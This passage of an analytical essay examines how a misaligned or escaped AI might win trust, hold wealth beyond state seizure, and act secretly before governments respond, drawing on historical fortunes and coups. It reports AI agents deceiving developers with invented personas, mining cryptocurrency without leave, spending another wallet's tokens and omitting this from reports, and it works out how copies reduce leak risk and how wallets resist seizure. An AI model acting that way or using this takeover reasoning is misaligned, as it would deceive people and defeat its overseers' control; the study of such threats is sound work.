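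Payment in advance needs no third party, but it moves the risk to the AI, since a worker can take the money and disappear. Paying in instalments splits the risk between them. If a $10,000 job is divided into ten stages, neither side can lose much more than $1,000 at a time. Whoever acts last can still cheat at the final stage without losing anything later, unless they hope to do business again.

A record of kept bargains gives both sides that hope. Resnick and colleagues, in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), had an established seller offer matching lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots under the established name. An AI could build a similar record through thousands of small deals at once.

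Keeping small bargains is weak evidence that an AI will keep a big one. Suppose a partner thinks an AI is equally likely to be honest or to be waiting for a large enough gain to break its word. Either kind of AI would keep fifty small promises, so after fifty kept promises the partner should still think the two are equally likely.

The AI could also hide what it is from office staff, as it might from warehouse guards. A bookkeeper who thinks she works for an ordinary company will trust it to pay her, and if it doesn't, she can take it to court. For routine work, this deception is probably the easiest substitute for kinship or a shared future. But it can't support a promise that depends on who the employer really is, and if she finds out, she'll have good reason to doubt everything else the AI told her.

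### How people treat AI partners in experiments

Researchers have tested cooperation with AI mostly in simple games for small sums. In the earlier work, people were more willing to take advantage of machines than of other people, though they did not especially distrust machines. *Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played against either another person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a human would, but they repaid its cooperation less often than a human's.

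In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared players in Japan and the United States. The Americans exploited cooperative AIs more than cooperative people, while the Japanese treated the two about equally. An AI that pays in advance might therefore lose more money to dishonest workers in some countries than in others.

Hiding the AI's involvement seems to remove much of the problem. Dvorak and colleagues, in *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (2025), had 3,552 people play two-person games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decision. People who knew ChatGPT was deciding were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative. Those who knew only that it might be deciding behaved much as they did with a human.

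Secrecy is a disadvantage over a longer period. In *Humans Learn to Prefer Trustworthy AI over Human Partners* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had 975 people play games in which they chose partners from mixed groups of humans and bots, where the bots were more generous. When the researchers hid which players were bots, people credited humans with some of the bots' good behaviour, and the bots gained no advantage. When the researchers labelled the bots, people avoided them at first, then learned that the bots paid better and increasingly chose them.

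So an AI could earn trust openly if it behaved well for long enough. But the players in these games had no reason to fear that the AI wanted power. A player who risks a few dollars on a bot may be much more careful with one that asks to rent his warehouse without explaining why.

### Invented acquaintances

An AI without relatives can invent people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the usual safety filters off. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the exercise.

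Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The model denied the accusation under the name it had used to submit the code. It also posed as an engineer in Germany, agreed that the code was clean, and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. In *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Demir says the replies made him wonder whether he had accused someone wrongly. He checked with Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the code.

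AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The task was very hard, and faulty instructions sometimes made it look impossible within the rules. AISI could not be sure when the model understood that its targets were real. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often in replays.

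A fake acquaintance can make one party's opinion look as if others share it, which is part of what an in-law's recommendation does. An AI agent can even pass its accounts on to successors. AISI found that one agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them.

Acciaiuoli's friends would have forfeited 20,000 florins and some of their good name if he had broken his word, so their support meant something. The invented German engineer had nothing to lose. When he turned out to be a fraud, GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended the account, but the AI could have opened another. Anyone who knows how easily an AI can do this should give little weight to a stranger's endorsement. Invented people also can't marry anyone or serve as hostages.

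People using false identities can gain real standing if they are patient. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began doing useful work on XZ Utils, a compression program found in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably also false, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged its overworked volunteer maintainer to share control. He did, and in early 2024, after more than two years of earning his trust, Jia Tan added a hidden back door. A Microsoft engineer found it within weeks, after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than usual. An AI could run many such identities at once, though each would still need time and real work to become convincing.

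### Promises about life after an AI has won

None of these substitutes works well for the largest thing an AI could offer, which is good treatment once it is in charge. The political scientist James Fearon explains the difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state gaining strength can't credibly promise not to use it later.

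Suppose people and an AI have to divide something worth 100, and a conflict would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Today people would win 70% of the time, so a conflict is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to them and 30 − 10 = 20 to the AI. Both would be better off with a peaceful split of 65 to 35.

Now suppose that in five years people would win only 20% of the time. A conflict would then be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the AI, so it would never willingly leave people with more than 30, whatever it had promised. If people foresee this, they do better to fight now, which is worth 60 to them, even though both sides would prefer the 65–35 split.

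Promising 90 instead of 65 would not help, because the AI would have even more reason to break its word. It could hand over at least 30 now, in a form that it couldn't take back, but it may not have that much. A deposit in escrow would not work either, because the AI would have replaced the order that the escrow company and the courts belong to, and the money might belong to that order too. A trader has a reason not to cheat because he would lose future business, but an AI that had won completely would no longer need anyone's business.

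Human rulers rarely win so completely. After 1434 the Medici still needed supporters to fill the city's offices, which gave those supporters some reason to expect fair treatment. A human-level AI would also need people for a while, because robots are still clumsy. Its promises to the technicians who repair its chips could be credible for as long as it needed their work, but it would have much less reason to keep a promise to a retired guard.

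In theory an AI could prove its intentions in a way that no duke could, by giving a partner a copy of itself to test. But the partner can't put the copy in charge of the world to see what it does, and asking it is an unreliable way to find out how it would act. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the British incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

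Even a doubtful promise may attract people who expect little from the present order. Suppose an AI offers an official $100 million if it wins. He thinks it has a 5% chance of winning and, if it does, a 20% chance of paying, so the offer is worth $1 million to him. If helping means risking a career and a pension worth $2 million, he should refuse. Someone who already expects to go to prison might accept. A president who is losing a civil war might also accept, and he could bring his army to the AI's side.

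## Holding wealth that a state can confiscate

An AI that promises an official $100 million has to keep the money somewhere until it pays him. Rich people in the past kept their wealth in land, goods, loans and company shares, and a determined ruler could take most of it.

### The Templars, Coeur and Khodorkovsky

On 13 October 1307, Philip IV of France arrested most of the Knights Templar in his kingdom and seized their houses and land. The order owned estates across France, ran a bank in Paris that had long looked after the royal treasury, and had lent money to the king. Philip had sent his officials secret instructions for the arrests on 14 September. The order's grand master, Jacques de Molay, helped to carry the coffin at a royal funeral the day before the arrests.

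The Templars had soldiers, but most were in Cyprus, while the brothers in France mainly managed farms and accounts. The order was also supposed to answer only to the pope. Clement V protested the arrests in France, then told other rulers to arrest Templars too. When he dissolved the order in 1312, he gave most of its property to a rival order, the Hospitallers, who had to pay the French crown 200,000 livres to settle its claims.

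Jacques Coeur lost his fortune more slowly. He had lent Charles VII much of the money to reconquer Normandy from the English, and many courtiers also owed him money. On 31 July 1451 the king had him arrested on charges that included poisoning the king's mistress. The court dropped that charge, but in May 1453 it convicted him of others, ordered him to pay 400,000 écus and confiscated his property. Royal officials spent about four years tracing and selling his houses, mines and cloth. Antoine de Chabannes, one of the men who had judged him, got Coeur's estate at Saint-Fargeau.

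Coeur's loans had given the king and his courtiers a reason to ruin him. He escaped from prison in 1454 and got away to Rome with the help of Jean de Village, his nephew by marriage. De Village was beyond the king's reach in Marseille, which did not yet belong to France.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia and funded opposition parties. On 25 October 2003 armed agents arrested him when his plane stopped to refuel in Siberia. Within a week prosecutors had frozen about 40% of the company's shares. The government then demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes, and in December 2004 it auctioned the company's main oil-producing unit for about $9 billion. The buyer was an almost unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days.

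Khodorkovsky and his partners held their shares through a company in Gibraltar, and after his arrest, control of his stake passed to a partner in Israel. Yukos persuaded a court in Texas to forbid the auction. None of this helped much, because the oil wells were in Russia. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

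Rulers left many other fortunes alone. A king who robs one banker will find it harder to borrow from the next, and he can usually collect more over the years by taxing a rich man than by ruining him. These incentives would protect an AI less. If a government seized money from an AI that had escaped from its developer, other investors would not be scared, and they might well approve.

### An owner that the law does not recognise

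Coeur could own a house, but under current law an AI is itself the property of whoever creates it, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The owner can copy, change or delete the AI and take anything it earns. Someone who makes a deal with the AI can break that deal without penalty, since the AI can't sue.

Some American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in its statutes, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems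 nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It would also stop them from acting as property owners or managers, as *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition* notes.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, and the case was still pending in June. These laws make little difference to an AI in hiding, which would not ask a court to recognise it, but they matter more to one that wants to own property openly.

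An AI might try to hold wealth through a company, since a company is a legal person. In the 2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write rules that put software in charge, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days. Even where this works, someone has to file the papers, and a bank will ask which people own or control the business before it opens an account. The AI could forge documents, or it could pay a real person to answer the bank's questions, but then it would again depend on a human.

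That human, the front person, can keep the money. A soldier who turns on his employer has to win a fight, but a front person already legally owns the property. By the earlier rule for hired soldiers, loyalty costs at least (1−δ)pV a year. The chance p that a betrayal works was 15% for the soldiers, but it might be 95% for a front person. If he holds $10 million (V) and the job has a 90% chance of lasting another year (δ), the AI has to pay him at least $950,000 a year.

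Dividing the money among a hundred front people would limit the damage any one of them could do, but the AI would still pay the same total. It could lower that total by threatening to send the police evidence of a front person's own crimes, but he might then go to the police first.

### Cryptocurrency and the sellers of compute

An AI can hold cryptocurrency without a bank or a front person. Anyone who knows a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and opening a wallet doesn't require a name. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that this creates dangers that ordinary money does not, and recommends kill switches for agents and the programs they control.

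*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a long survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group with members at several universities. The University of Bern (2026) announced it in June. The survey discusses "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets and social media accounts. Someone might release one deliberately, or a customer service agent might escape and copy itself.

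Allen and colleagues say such agents still can't copy themselves to outside infrastructure without help, and that identity checks are a particular difficulty. Their evidence is the older RepliBench study. The agents in Palisade's test hijacked machines instead of renting them, so they didn't have to pass identity checks.

Cryptocurrency is also easier to freeze than people tend to think. Payments between agents overwhelmingly use *stablecoins*, tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, because the prices of other tokens fluctuate too much. Allen and colleagues point out that Circle and Tether, which issue the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, but the AI may need dollars to pay suppliers who don't take bitcoin, and financial regulation mainly applies where people exchange one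 for the other.

It is less clear whom a government could prosecute. The rules apply to a person or firm that operates a financial service, and Allen and colleagues ask who that would be if no human directs an agent's transactions. But a government can take the money without a defendant. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the law should attach duties to an agent's assets so that courts can freeze or seize its funds, while the people who enabled or profited from the agent stay liable too.

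Investigators can also seize bitcoin by finding the key. In 2022 American agents decrypted a file of keys in a suspect's online storage account and took about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that hackers had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. If every copy of an AI has the full set of keys, police need to capture only one copy. The AI could use a wallet that requires, say, three signatures out of five, with each key on a different machine. A thief or a police force that seized one machine could not then move the bitcoin, but the AI would lose everything in the wallet if any three keys disappeared.

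Some agents don't have sole control of their wallet. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy of an agent can have its own wallet, all the copies can share one that the developer set up, or each can keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the shared wallet and the surplus payments to appear first, because both make money for the developer. If the copies share a wallet, the developer can stop the whole operation by emptying it.

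Even a wallet that nobody can seize only lets the AI pay for things. Qu and colleagues note that an agent with plenty of money still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires identification, so shutting down the host can disable it. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for computing and access to AI models, but if one closes the agent's account, the agent has to find another.

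Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which the agent survives if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. An AI that loses ten copies a day and starts twelve will grow, but it needs sellers of computing power for all twelve. A government that can't find the AI's wallet could instead require every large cloud company to identify its customers, which would push the AI towards small sellers and hijacked devices. Khodorkovsky's partners had a similar problem, because their shares were safe in Gibraltar but the state could still seize the wells.

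### What an escaped AI could sell

An escaped AI also carries something valuable in its weights. Mark Xu makes this argument in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (2021), which he wrote from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the work people do.)

Xu starts from a common story in which a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice. Alice escapes and grows faster than Alpha because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra effort needed to make an AI do what its owner wants. It then takes over the world. Xu doubts this, because Alpha would begin with between 100 and a million times as many resources as Alice.

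He compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, or 0.01% of what the fund has. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which make up much of its value and which a rival would pay for, so the employee may have taken closer to 10% of the fund's value. Alice would have taken even more of what makes Alpha valuable, because Alice is Alpha's main product.

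To estimate what Alice's weights would be worth to a rival firm, Beta, Xu makes three assumptions:

- A monopoly on the AI is worth one to three times what it cost to train. If it were worth thirty times as much, investors who saw this coming would already have spent far more on training.
- Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the total profit.
- Beta gets between 10% and 50% of the market.

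Xu puts the result at $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The lower figure is $1 trillion × ½ × 10%. The same calculation for the upper figure gives $750 billion ($3 trillion × ½ × 50%), so his $1.5 trillion seems to leave out the halving.

On the corrected figures, the weights are worth 5% to 75% of the training cost. Nobody has yet spent a trillion dollars training one model, but a model that cost $1 billion would be worth $50 million to $750 million to Beta, which is still a very good start for an AI with no other money.

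But competition could cut profits by much more than half. Suppose a monopolist charges $10 for a task that costs $2 to run, for a profit of $8. Two firms selling the same AI might undercut each other until the price is $3 and the profit is $1. Total profit would then be at most an eighth of what it was, unless the lower price brought in many more customers. Using an eighth instead of a half, Xu's trillion-dollar AI is worth about $12 billion to $190 billion. Beta would also have to worry that Alice might later sell the same file to a third firm, and Alice has no good way to prove that it won't.

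Beta might not trust the seller. Xu gives this distrust, customers' loyalty to Alpha, and laws against pirated software as reasons why Beta might get only a small share of the market. Distrust could also prevent the sale, since Beta would be installing a model known to have turned on its last owner. Beta could also face prosecution for buying stolen goods. A firm in a country that Alpha can't legally sell to might take the risk, because it would have less to fear from Alpha's lawyers and no lawful way to get the same model.

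Alice would also have trouble getting paid, because Beta has no need to pay once it has the weights, and may get a useless file if it pays first. Alice could keep the weights and sell only its work, but then it would need its own compute, and Beta would pay much less. The hedge fund's employee can join a rival and draw a salary for years, but once Beta has Alice's weights, it can retrain them and run as many copies as it likes without paying them.

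### Catching up with a richer rival

If the AI does get some money, how long would it take to catch up with its developer? Suppose the developer starts with G times as much wealth, and both reinvest everything. If the AI's wealth grows by a factor a each year and the developer's by a factor r, the gap shrinks by a factor of a/r each year. It closes after

years = ln(G) / ln(a/r).

Xu's hedge-fund employee starts 10,000 times poorer than the fund. If his wealth doubles each year relative to the fund's, he needs ln(10,000)/ln(2), or about 13 years, to catch up. If he earns a more ordinary 10% a year and the fund earns 5%, he needs ln(10,000)/ln(1.10/1.05), or about 198 years.

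The formula ignores confiscation. If there is a 10% chance each year that a government finds and takes the AI's wealth, the chance of keeping it for t years is 0.9 to the power t. The table shows how much this matters.

| Yearly growth, AI against rival | Time to close a 10,000-fold gap | Chance of no seizure before then | Time to close a tenfold gap | Chance of no seizure before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
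| 110% against 5% | 13 years | 25% | 3.3 years | 70% |
| 30% against 5% | 43 years | 1% | 11 years | 32% |
| 10% against 5% | 198 years | About one in a billion | 49 years | 0.5% |

The tenfold gap is the better guide if Xu is right that the AI takes about a tenth of its developer's value with it. But the AI has to sell what it takes before it has any money, and that sale may never happen. Paying front people to hold its fortune also slows its growth. An AI that earns 10% a year and pays them 9.5% of its fortune grows by only 0.5%, so it never catches a rival growing at 5%.

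Some fortunes grow faster than they could through reinvestment alone. BlackRock manages more than $10 trillion, almost all of which belongs to its clients. An AI with a good trading record could attract other people's money in the same way, but the clients could withdraw it as soon as they had doubts about who was managing it. Theft could also be faster than investment, but it would give more people a reason to look for the thief.

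An AI also doesn't have to match its developer's wealth to be dangerous. Crassus was dangerous without ever owning more than the Roman state did. The arithmetic is mainly a reason to doubt that an AI could quietly invest its way to dominance, since at ordinary returns it would have to stay hidden for decades or even centuries.

### Property as a reason not to rebel

Wealth that a ruler can take is also a reason to stay on good terms with him. Suppose a magnate has a fortune of 100. Rebelling would give him a 20% chance of having 300 and otherwise leave him with nothing. The expected value of rebelling is 60, less than he already has, so he does better not to rebel. Someone who owns nothing and expects never to own anything would take the same gamble.

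Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI without rights is in the second position. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, which might win or lose a fight with humanity. Their model is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have had if neither had attacked.

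Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it, because an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to delete or retrain it. A right not to be shut down would not be enough either. Such a right would help the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would have little reason to expect people to keep respecting it. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

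They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. If each side expects to gain more than 2,000 from future trade, it does better by leaving a peaceful opponent alone than by attacking for 5,000. On these numbers, a side that expects an attack should still attack first, so the trade also has to convince each side that the other wants to keep trading.

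Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when an AI would buy what it needs and when it would steal it. Most of the paper is about AIs far stronger than people, but in its simplest case people can still punish theft. Suppose the AI gets 60 from honest trade and 100 from a theft that goes unpunished, and loses 40 if people punish it. If the chance of punishment is q, theft is worth 100(1−q) − 40q on average, and the AI trades honestly once q is above 29%. If people could also confiscate property worth 100 to the AI, a 17% chance of punishment would be enough. An AI that expects its owner to delete it whatever it does gains nothing from honest trade and loses nothing if punished, so it steals unless punishment is certain.

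One worry about giving AIs rights is that people could no longer switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already limits human rights when there is good reason and a fair procedure, and could limit an AI's rights in the same way. That may reassure people more than it would an AI, since trials did not protect the fortunes of Coeur or Khodorkovsky. If the magnate in the first example thinks there is an even chance that the king will take his fortune even if he stays at home, staying is worth only 50 to him, and he should rebel.

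*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and proposes making an AI's ownership of its weights and compute as secure as a person's right to their own body. It argues that even a superintelligent AI would have reason to keep such an agreement, because the agreement would also protect it from other AIs. Even if that argument holds for AIs in general, promising this to a misaligned AI would be dangerous, because people could not take back its compute if they had misjudged it.

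It is also unclear who would own the wealth. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves, and AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) lists the same question among its topics. If a thousand copies own property separately, fining one may not deter the rest. If they own it together, one disloyal copy could spend it all.

Property didn't always restrain rich humans. Crassus was one of the wealthiest men in Rome when he set out for Parthia, and Wallenstein owned several duchies when he began his secret talks with the enemy. These cases are only weak evidence against Salib and Goldstein's argument, because a list of people who tried to buy power leaves out the rich men who decided they had too much to lose. An AI with legal rights and a billion dollars would have more reason to keep the peace than one with neither, but it could also use the money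 to fund a rebellion.

Most people value a second fortune less than the first, which makes them cautious. Suppose the magnate's chance of success rises to 40%, so that rebelling yields 120 on average. He might still refuse, because 300 would not make his life three times as good as 100 would. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value 300 three times as much as 100, so it would rebel. Nobody yet knows whether a real misaligned AI would have goals that lead it to reason this way.

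An AI with a hidden fortune has something to lose even if it has no rights. It can keep paying for compute as long as nobody finds the money, and an open bid for power would put that at risk. This gives the AI a reason to wait, but a weak one, because a government can unintentionally remove that reason by moving to seize the money. Prigozhin marched on Moscow after the defence ministry had set a date for taking over his men. An AI that learned the authorities were about to freeze its accounts would also have a deadline, and very little to lose by acting before it.

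## Acting in secret and at speed before a government responds

An AI that learns officials are about to freeze its accounts has to use its money before they do. Rich people who planned to seize power also had to act before officials could stop them, though most didn't know how much time they had.

Let B be the time it takes to turn money into usable force, counted from the first step of the plan. D is the time before someone who could stop the plan finds out about it, and R is the time that person then takes to act. The buyer is ready first only if

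B < D + R.

He can reduce B by working faster and increase D by keeping his plan secret. He has less control over R, apart from choosing a slow opponent. Being ready first does not guarantee success. Prigozhin turned back even though his column was most of the way to Moscow and the army was still preparing its defences.

### The 2004 coup plot in Equatorial Guinea

On 7 March 2004, a Boeing 727 carrying nearly 70 men, most of them former South African soldiers, landed in Harare, Zimbabwe. The plan was to fly on to Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich African country, and overthrow its president. Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, led the operation, and private backers paid for it. Mark Thatcher, the son of a former British prime minister, later pleaded guilty in a South African court over money he had provided for a helicopter.

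Equatorial Guinea sued Mann and several others in London. *President of the State of Equatorial Guinea & Ors v Logo Ltd* (Davis, 2005) sets out the government's account of the plot without ruling on whether it was true. By that account, planning began in March 2003. The plotters meant to install Severo Moto, an opposition politician living in Spain, who promised Mann state money, a well-paid job and immunity from prosecution. About 20 men went ahead to the capital, Malabo, to gather intelligence and join the attack. Mann at first denied the plot but later admitted his part in it.

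The plane had stopped in Harare to pick up weapons. Chaskalson (2004), in *Kaunda and Others v President of the Republic of South Africa*, quotes the criminal charges, which list weapons including 61 rifles, 20 light machine guns and 150 hand grenades. The Zimbabwean authorities arrested the men before anyone loaded the weapons. The men said they had taken a job guarding a mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Police in Malabo arrested the advance group within two days.

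By then, word of the plot had been leaking for months. The Independent reported that Johann Smith, a former South African special forces commander, had sent two British intelligence officers detailed warnings in December 2003 and January 2004, including names and an expected date. The Foreign Office minister Symons (2004) told Parliament that Britain had no record of receiving them before May. By her account, Britain's first intelligence came from another government on 29 January, and Spanish newspapers and radio reported a possible coup the next day.

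Britain did very little with this information. An official questioned a man who had past links to a private military company, and the man said he knew nothing. The Foreign Office also changed its travel advice to mention possible unrest. It did not warn Equatorial Guinea, partly because the other government had shared the report on condition that Britain not pass it on, and partly because nobody was sure the report was right. A similar rumour in October had come to nothing.

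Other governments acted. Equatorial Guinea said Angola warned it on 5 March and that it then moved soldiers to Malabo. In *The Respondents' Written Submissions*, the South African government's lawyers described co-operation between South Africa and Zimbabwe that led to the arrests, but denied that the two countries had set a trap. Whether South Africa passed on intelligence before the plane left remained in dispute.

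B was therefore about a year. If we count from the British report, D was between ten and eleven months, and the plotters still had 38 days in which Britain did nothing to stop them. They failed because they had to finish before any government that could stop the plan did so. South Africa could have kept the plane on the ground, Zimbabwe could have withheld the weapons, and Equatorial Guinea could have met the plane with soldiers. B had to be smaller than the lowest value of D + R among the three. The plotters missed that limit by hours, since the flight from Harare to Malabo would have taken only part of a night.

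Other mercenaries have taken power before a government could respond. In May 1978 the Frenchman Bob Denard landed about 50 men on the Comoros, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean, and overthrew the president on behalf of an exiled rival. They brought their weapons with them by sea, so they didn't have to collect any at a foreign airport. In 1981 a larger plot against the Seychelles, with some backing from the South African state, failed without a betrayal when a customs officer at the airport found a gun in the luggage of a man posing as a tourist.

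Copies make an AI harder to stop than Mann's men in one way. If servers in five countries each run a copy with full records, all five governments have to act to shut the AI down, and it survives until the slowest one does. An attack like Mann's needs its soldiers, weapons and transport all to arrive, so one government that acts quickly can stop it by intercepting any of them.

### How many people have to know

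If each of n insiders independently leaks with probability q, the plot stays secret with probability (1−q)ⁿ. With 50 insiders and a 2% chance each, that is 36%. The 2% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.5%, the plot would have a 78% chance of staying secret, and at 5%, an 8% chance.

Mann's two groups came to about 90 men. If each had a 2% chance of talking, the chance that none would talk was 16%, before counting the backers. Many of the men may have known very little, which would raise that chance. But people who hear about a job and turn it down can talk too. Smith said he first heard of the plot from former soldiers whom Mann's partner had approached. If half the men an employer asks refuse, he has to tell 40 to hire 20, which lowers the chance of secrecy from 67% to 45%.

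An AI could give most of the office work to copies of itself. If copies fill 45 of the 50 jobs, only five humans need to know about the plan. If each of them has a 2% chance of leaking it, there is about a 90% chance that all five keep quiet. A rich man could never have cut the number so far, because he needed human clerks, agents and lawyers.

Copies can leak as well. A copy may write its plans into logs that the owner of the hardware can read, without any decision to inform on anyone. Because of correlated failure, the copies' leaks are also not independent. The simplest way to include this is to treat the copies as one insider with a chance c of giving the plot away. With m human insiders, the chance of secrecy is then

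(1−c)(1−q)ᵐ.

With c at 5% and five humans, this gives 86%. In this model, going from 45 copies to 4,500 adds no risk of exposure, whereas 4,500 human insiders would make exposure practically certain. In reality, extra copies would add some risk, because each one leaves records that an investigator might read.

The AI needs human insiders again once it starts to hire fighters and buy weapons. Adding 25 guards, drivers and sellers raises m to 30 and lowers the chance of secrecy to 52%. Some of these people may have unusually good reasons to talk. Mann ordered his weapons from Zimbabwe Defence Industries, a company owned by the Zimbabwean state, which had the power to arrest him. An AI that went to a criminal dealer instead might end up negotiating with an undercover police officer.

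A misaligned AI could tell its recruits a false story, as it might with a bookkeeper, but that works less well with soldiers. A man who believes he is going to guard a mine still knows someone is arming 70 people, and he can mention it in a bar without meaning to betray anyone. Outsiders can sometimes detect the plot too. Smith reportedly noticed that the plotters had hired two fishing trawlers although only one of them had ever worked at sea.

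Investigators also traced the money, but only after the arrests. In May 2004 a bank in Guernsey handed over records of two companies linked to Mann. Bingham and Hoffmann (2006), in *Equatorial Guinea v. Bank of Scotland International & Ors*, say that the accounts had helped to identify some of the people involved, though the companies denied any part in the plot. An AI that hid its payments perfectly would have made that inquiry harder, but hiding them would not have stopped the soldiers from talking to Smith.

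### AI agents that took computing power and funds

Some AI agents have already used resources without permission, though on a small scale. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the model ROME, describes one case. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training the model to use software tools when a firewall at Alibaba's cloud business flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was typical of *cryptomining*, in which computers do calculations to earn cryptocurrency.

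The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept coming back, at irregular times and in several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with records of the model's actions, they found that the model had caused the traffic. It had used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and once it had opened a connection that could let an outside computer past the firewall. Nobody had asked for this, and its tasks didn't require it.

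The firewall flagged the activity without having to identify an AI as the source. The researchers took longer to find the source because they first looked for a more familiar one. A government that noticed money disappearing would probably also start by looking for a human thief, which would give a misaligned AI some extra time. However, the researchers regard the mining as a side effect of training by trial and error, so it is not good evidence that ROME was seeking wealth.

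In the second case, nothing raised an alarm. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and had to run its code on a test network, where transactions cost tokens with almost no real value. It had no tokens and no permission to spend any. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model tried to get free tokens and failed. It then checked 362 wallet addresses that anyone could access with publicly known passwords, found one with enough tokens, and used them.

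The model considered whether it was allowed to spend the tokens. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, in Tom's Guide, quotes its reasoning that they were "effectively abandoned". The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September while auditing old runs. OpenAI concluded that the model needed the owner's consent but had relied on its own guess that no harm would follow.

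So D was 91 days, even though OpenAI had the evidence from the first day. The model had only left something out of the summary that people were likely to read, and had not erased its reasoning or disguised the transaction. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which could have cut the delay to minutes. The low value of the tokens probably also helped keep the incident quiet, because nobody had lost enough to complain, whereas someone who had lost $10 million would have started looking at once.

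Once a developer does notice, it can act quickly. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI agents began editing a public wiki without permission on 24 May and stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared there. But a government can't respond to an incident that only the developer knows about, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told the magazine that a voluntary scheme OpenAI was planning would have limits.

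METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

We can't tell from the caught cases how many others went unnoticed. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents. If the company finds 80% of such incidents, it missed about five, but if it finds only 20%, it missed about 76. Agents that hide clumsily are also more likely to be caught, so the list may make AI agents look worse at hiding than they are.

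Developers can estimate how much misbehaviour their monitors miss by staging some and counting how often the monitors catch it. If monitors catch 45 of 50 staged thefts, that is good evidence of how often they would catch similar thefts, but weaker evidence of how often they would catch an AI that has noticed which thefts they tend to miss.

### How much time faster thinking saves

An AI can think much faster than a person, but only part of a plan consists of thinking. If a fraction f of the work is thinking, and the AI does that part s times faster, a build-up that used to take time T will take

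T × (1 − f + f/s).

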